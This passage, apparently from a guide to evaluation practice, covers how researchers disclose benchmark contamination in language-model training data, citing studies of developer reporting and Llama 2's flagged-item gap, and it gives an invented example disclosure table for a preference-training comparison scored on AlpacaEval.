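If none of these remedies is possible, the researcher can still report what leaked and make a narrower claim, though few developers do. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found enough information to judge the overlap for nine, of which four had open training data and five had published an analysis. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers code 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% fully reported their controls against direct leakage, and none covered all five kinds of contamination.

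Meta's report on Llama 2 is an early example of giving separate scores for flagged and unflagged items. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), the 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points higher on flagged than on unflagged items of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Only 8.4% of the items were flagged, so leaving them out would lower the overall score by about 0.6 points (0.084 × 7.4). A disclosure should therefore give the flagged share as well as the gap. Meta reported results for only two benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the others showed similar gaps.

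The reward model needs its own entry. RewardBench's leaderboard flagged models with known contamination, which can penalize developers who publish their data but not those who hide it. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang proposes instead labelling every reward model by its openness, as open data and weights, open weights only, or closed.

Some entries will have to be "unknown". Angulo and colleagues accept this answer in their disclosure form but ask for a reason: nobody outside the developer could verify the information, the researcher did not check it, or it is confidential. Readers can then tell whether the researcher could not find out or did not check.

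### A model disclosure statement

Mehta and Chen's overlap audit is a nearly complete statement for instruction-following benchmarks. It gives the matching rules, the result of planting known passages, the flagged items, and the gains with and without those items. It does not test the search on paraphrases or cover the base model's data.

The example below adds those points. In this invented experiment, a researcher trains two policies on the same preference pairs, one with a new method and one with DPO, then uses a reward model to compare their answers to AlpacaEval's prompts.

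| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data searched | All 60,000 preference pairs, including system messages and rejected answers, and all of the reward model's preference data |
| Method and threshold | 8-gram matches covering at least 50% of a benchmark prompt; whole-string search for prompts under eight words; embedding search for the 20 closest items, with a judge's verdict on each |
| Planted-passage recall | Exact copies 100 of 100; one word changed 94; paraphrases 78; translations 70. False alarms: 1 of 500 unrelated prompts |
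| Items flagged | 24 of 805 prompts (3.0%) in the policies' data: 15 copies and 9 paraphrases. None in the reward model's data |
| Result on all prompts | New method scores higher than DPO on 55.0% (95% interval 51.6% to 58.5%) |
| Result without flagged prompts | 54.8% (51.3% to 58.3%) |
| Result if the new method lost every flagged prompt | 53.2% (49.7% to 56.6%) |
| Reward model's provenance | Open data and weights; Qwen base model; HelpSteer2 with human labels; no role in training, labelling or selecting the policies |
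| What could not be checked | Base model's pre-training data: unknown, not verifiable. Training data of the model that wrote the preference answers: unknown, not assessed |
| Claim | The new method scores higher than DPO on requests like AlpacaEval's, according to this reward model. The lead is small, and retraining without the 24 prompts has not been tried |

The search flagged 24 prompts but missed 22% of the planted paraphrases, so a few more leaked prompts may remain. The exact method matters because developers measure overlap in different ways. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found that statistics can differ even between models from one developer, so "3% flagged" means little without the rule used to flag prompts.

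In this example, dropping the flagged prompts barely changes the result, but we can no longer rule out a tie in the worst case. Both policies trained on the same leaked prompts, so the leak is unlikely to explain all of the new method's wins on those prompts, though the new method may have learned more from them than DPO did. With only 60,000 pairs, retraining both policies without the leaked prompts is practical and would be better than debating how much the leak mattered.

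*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out that a paper can disclose everything and still rest on a contaminated training set. If most of a benchmark has leaked to one policy, and the researcher can't retrain that policy or write new prompts, they should leave its rank out of the claim.
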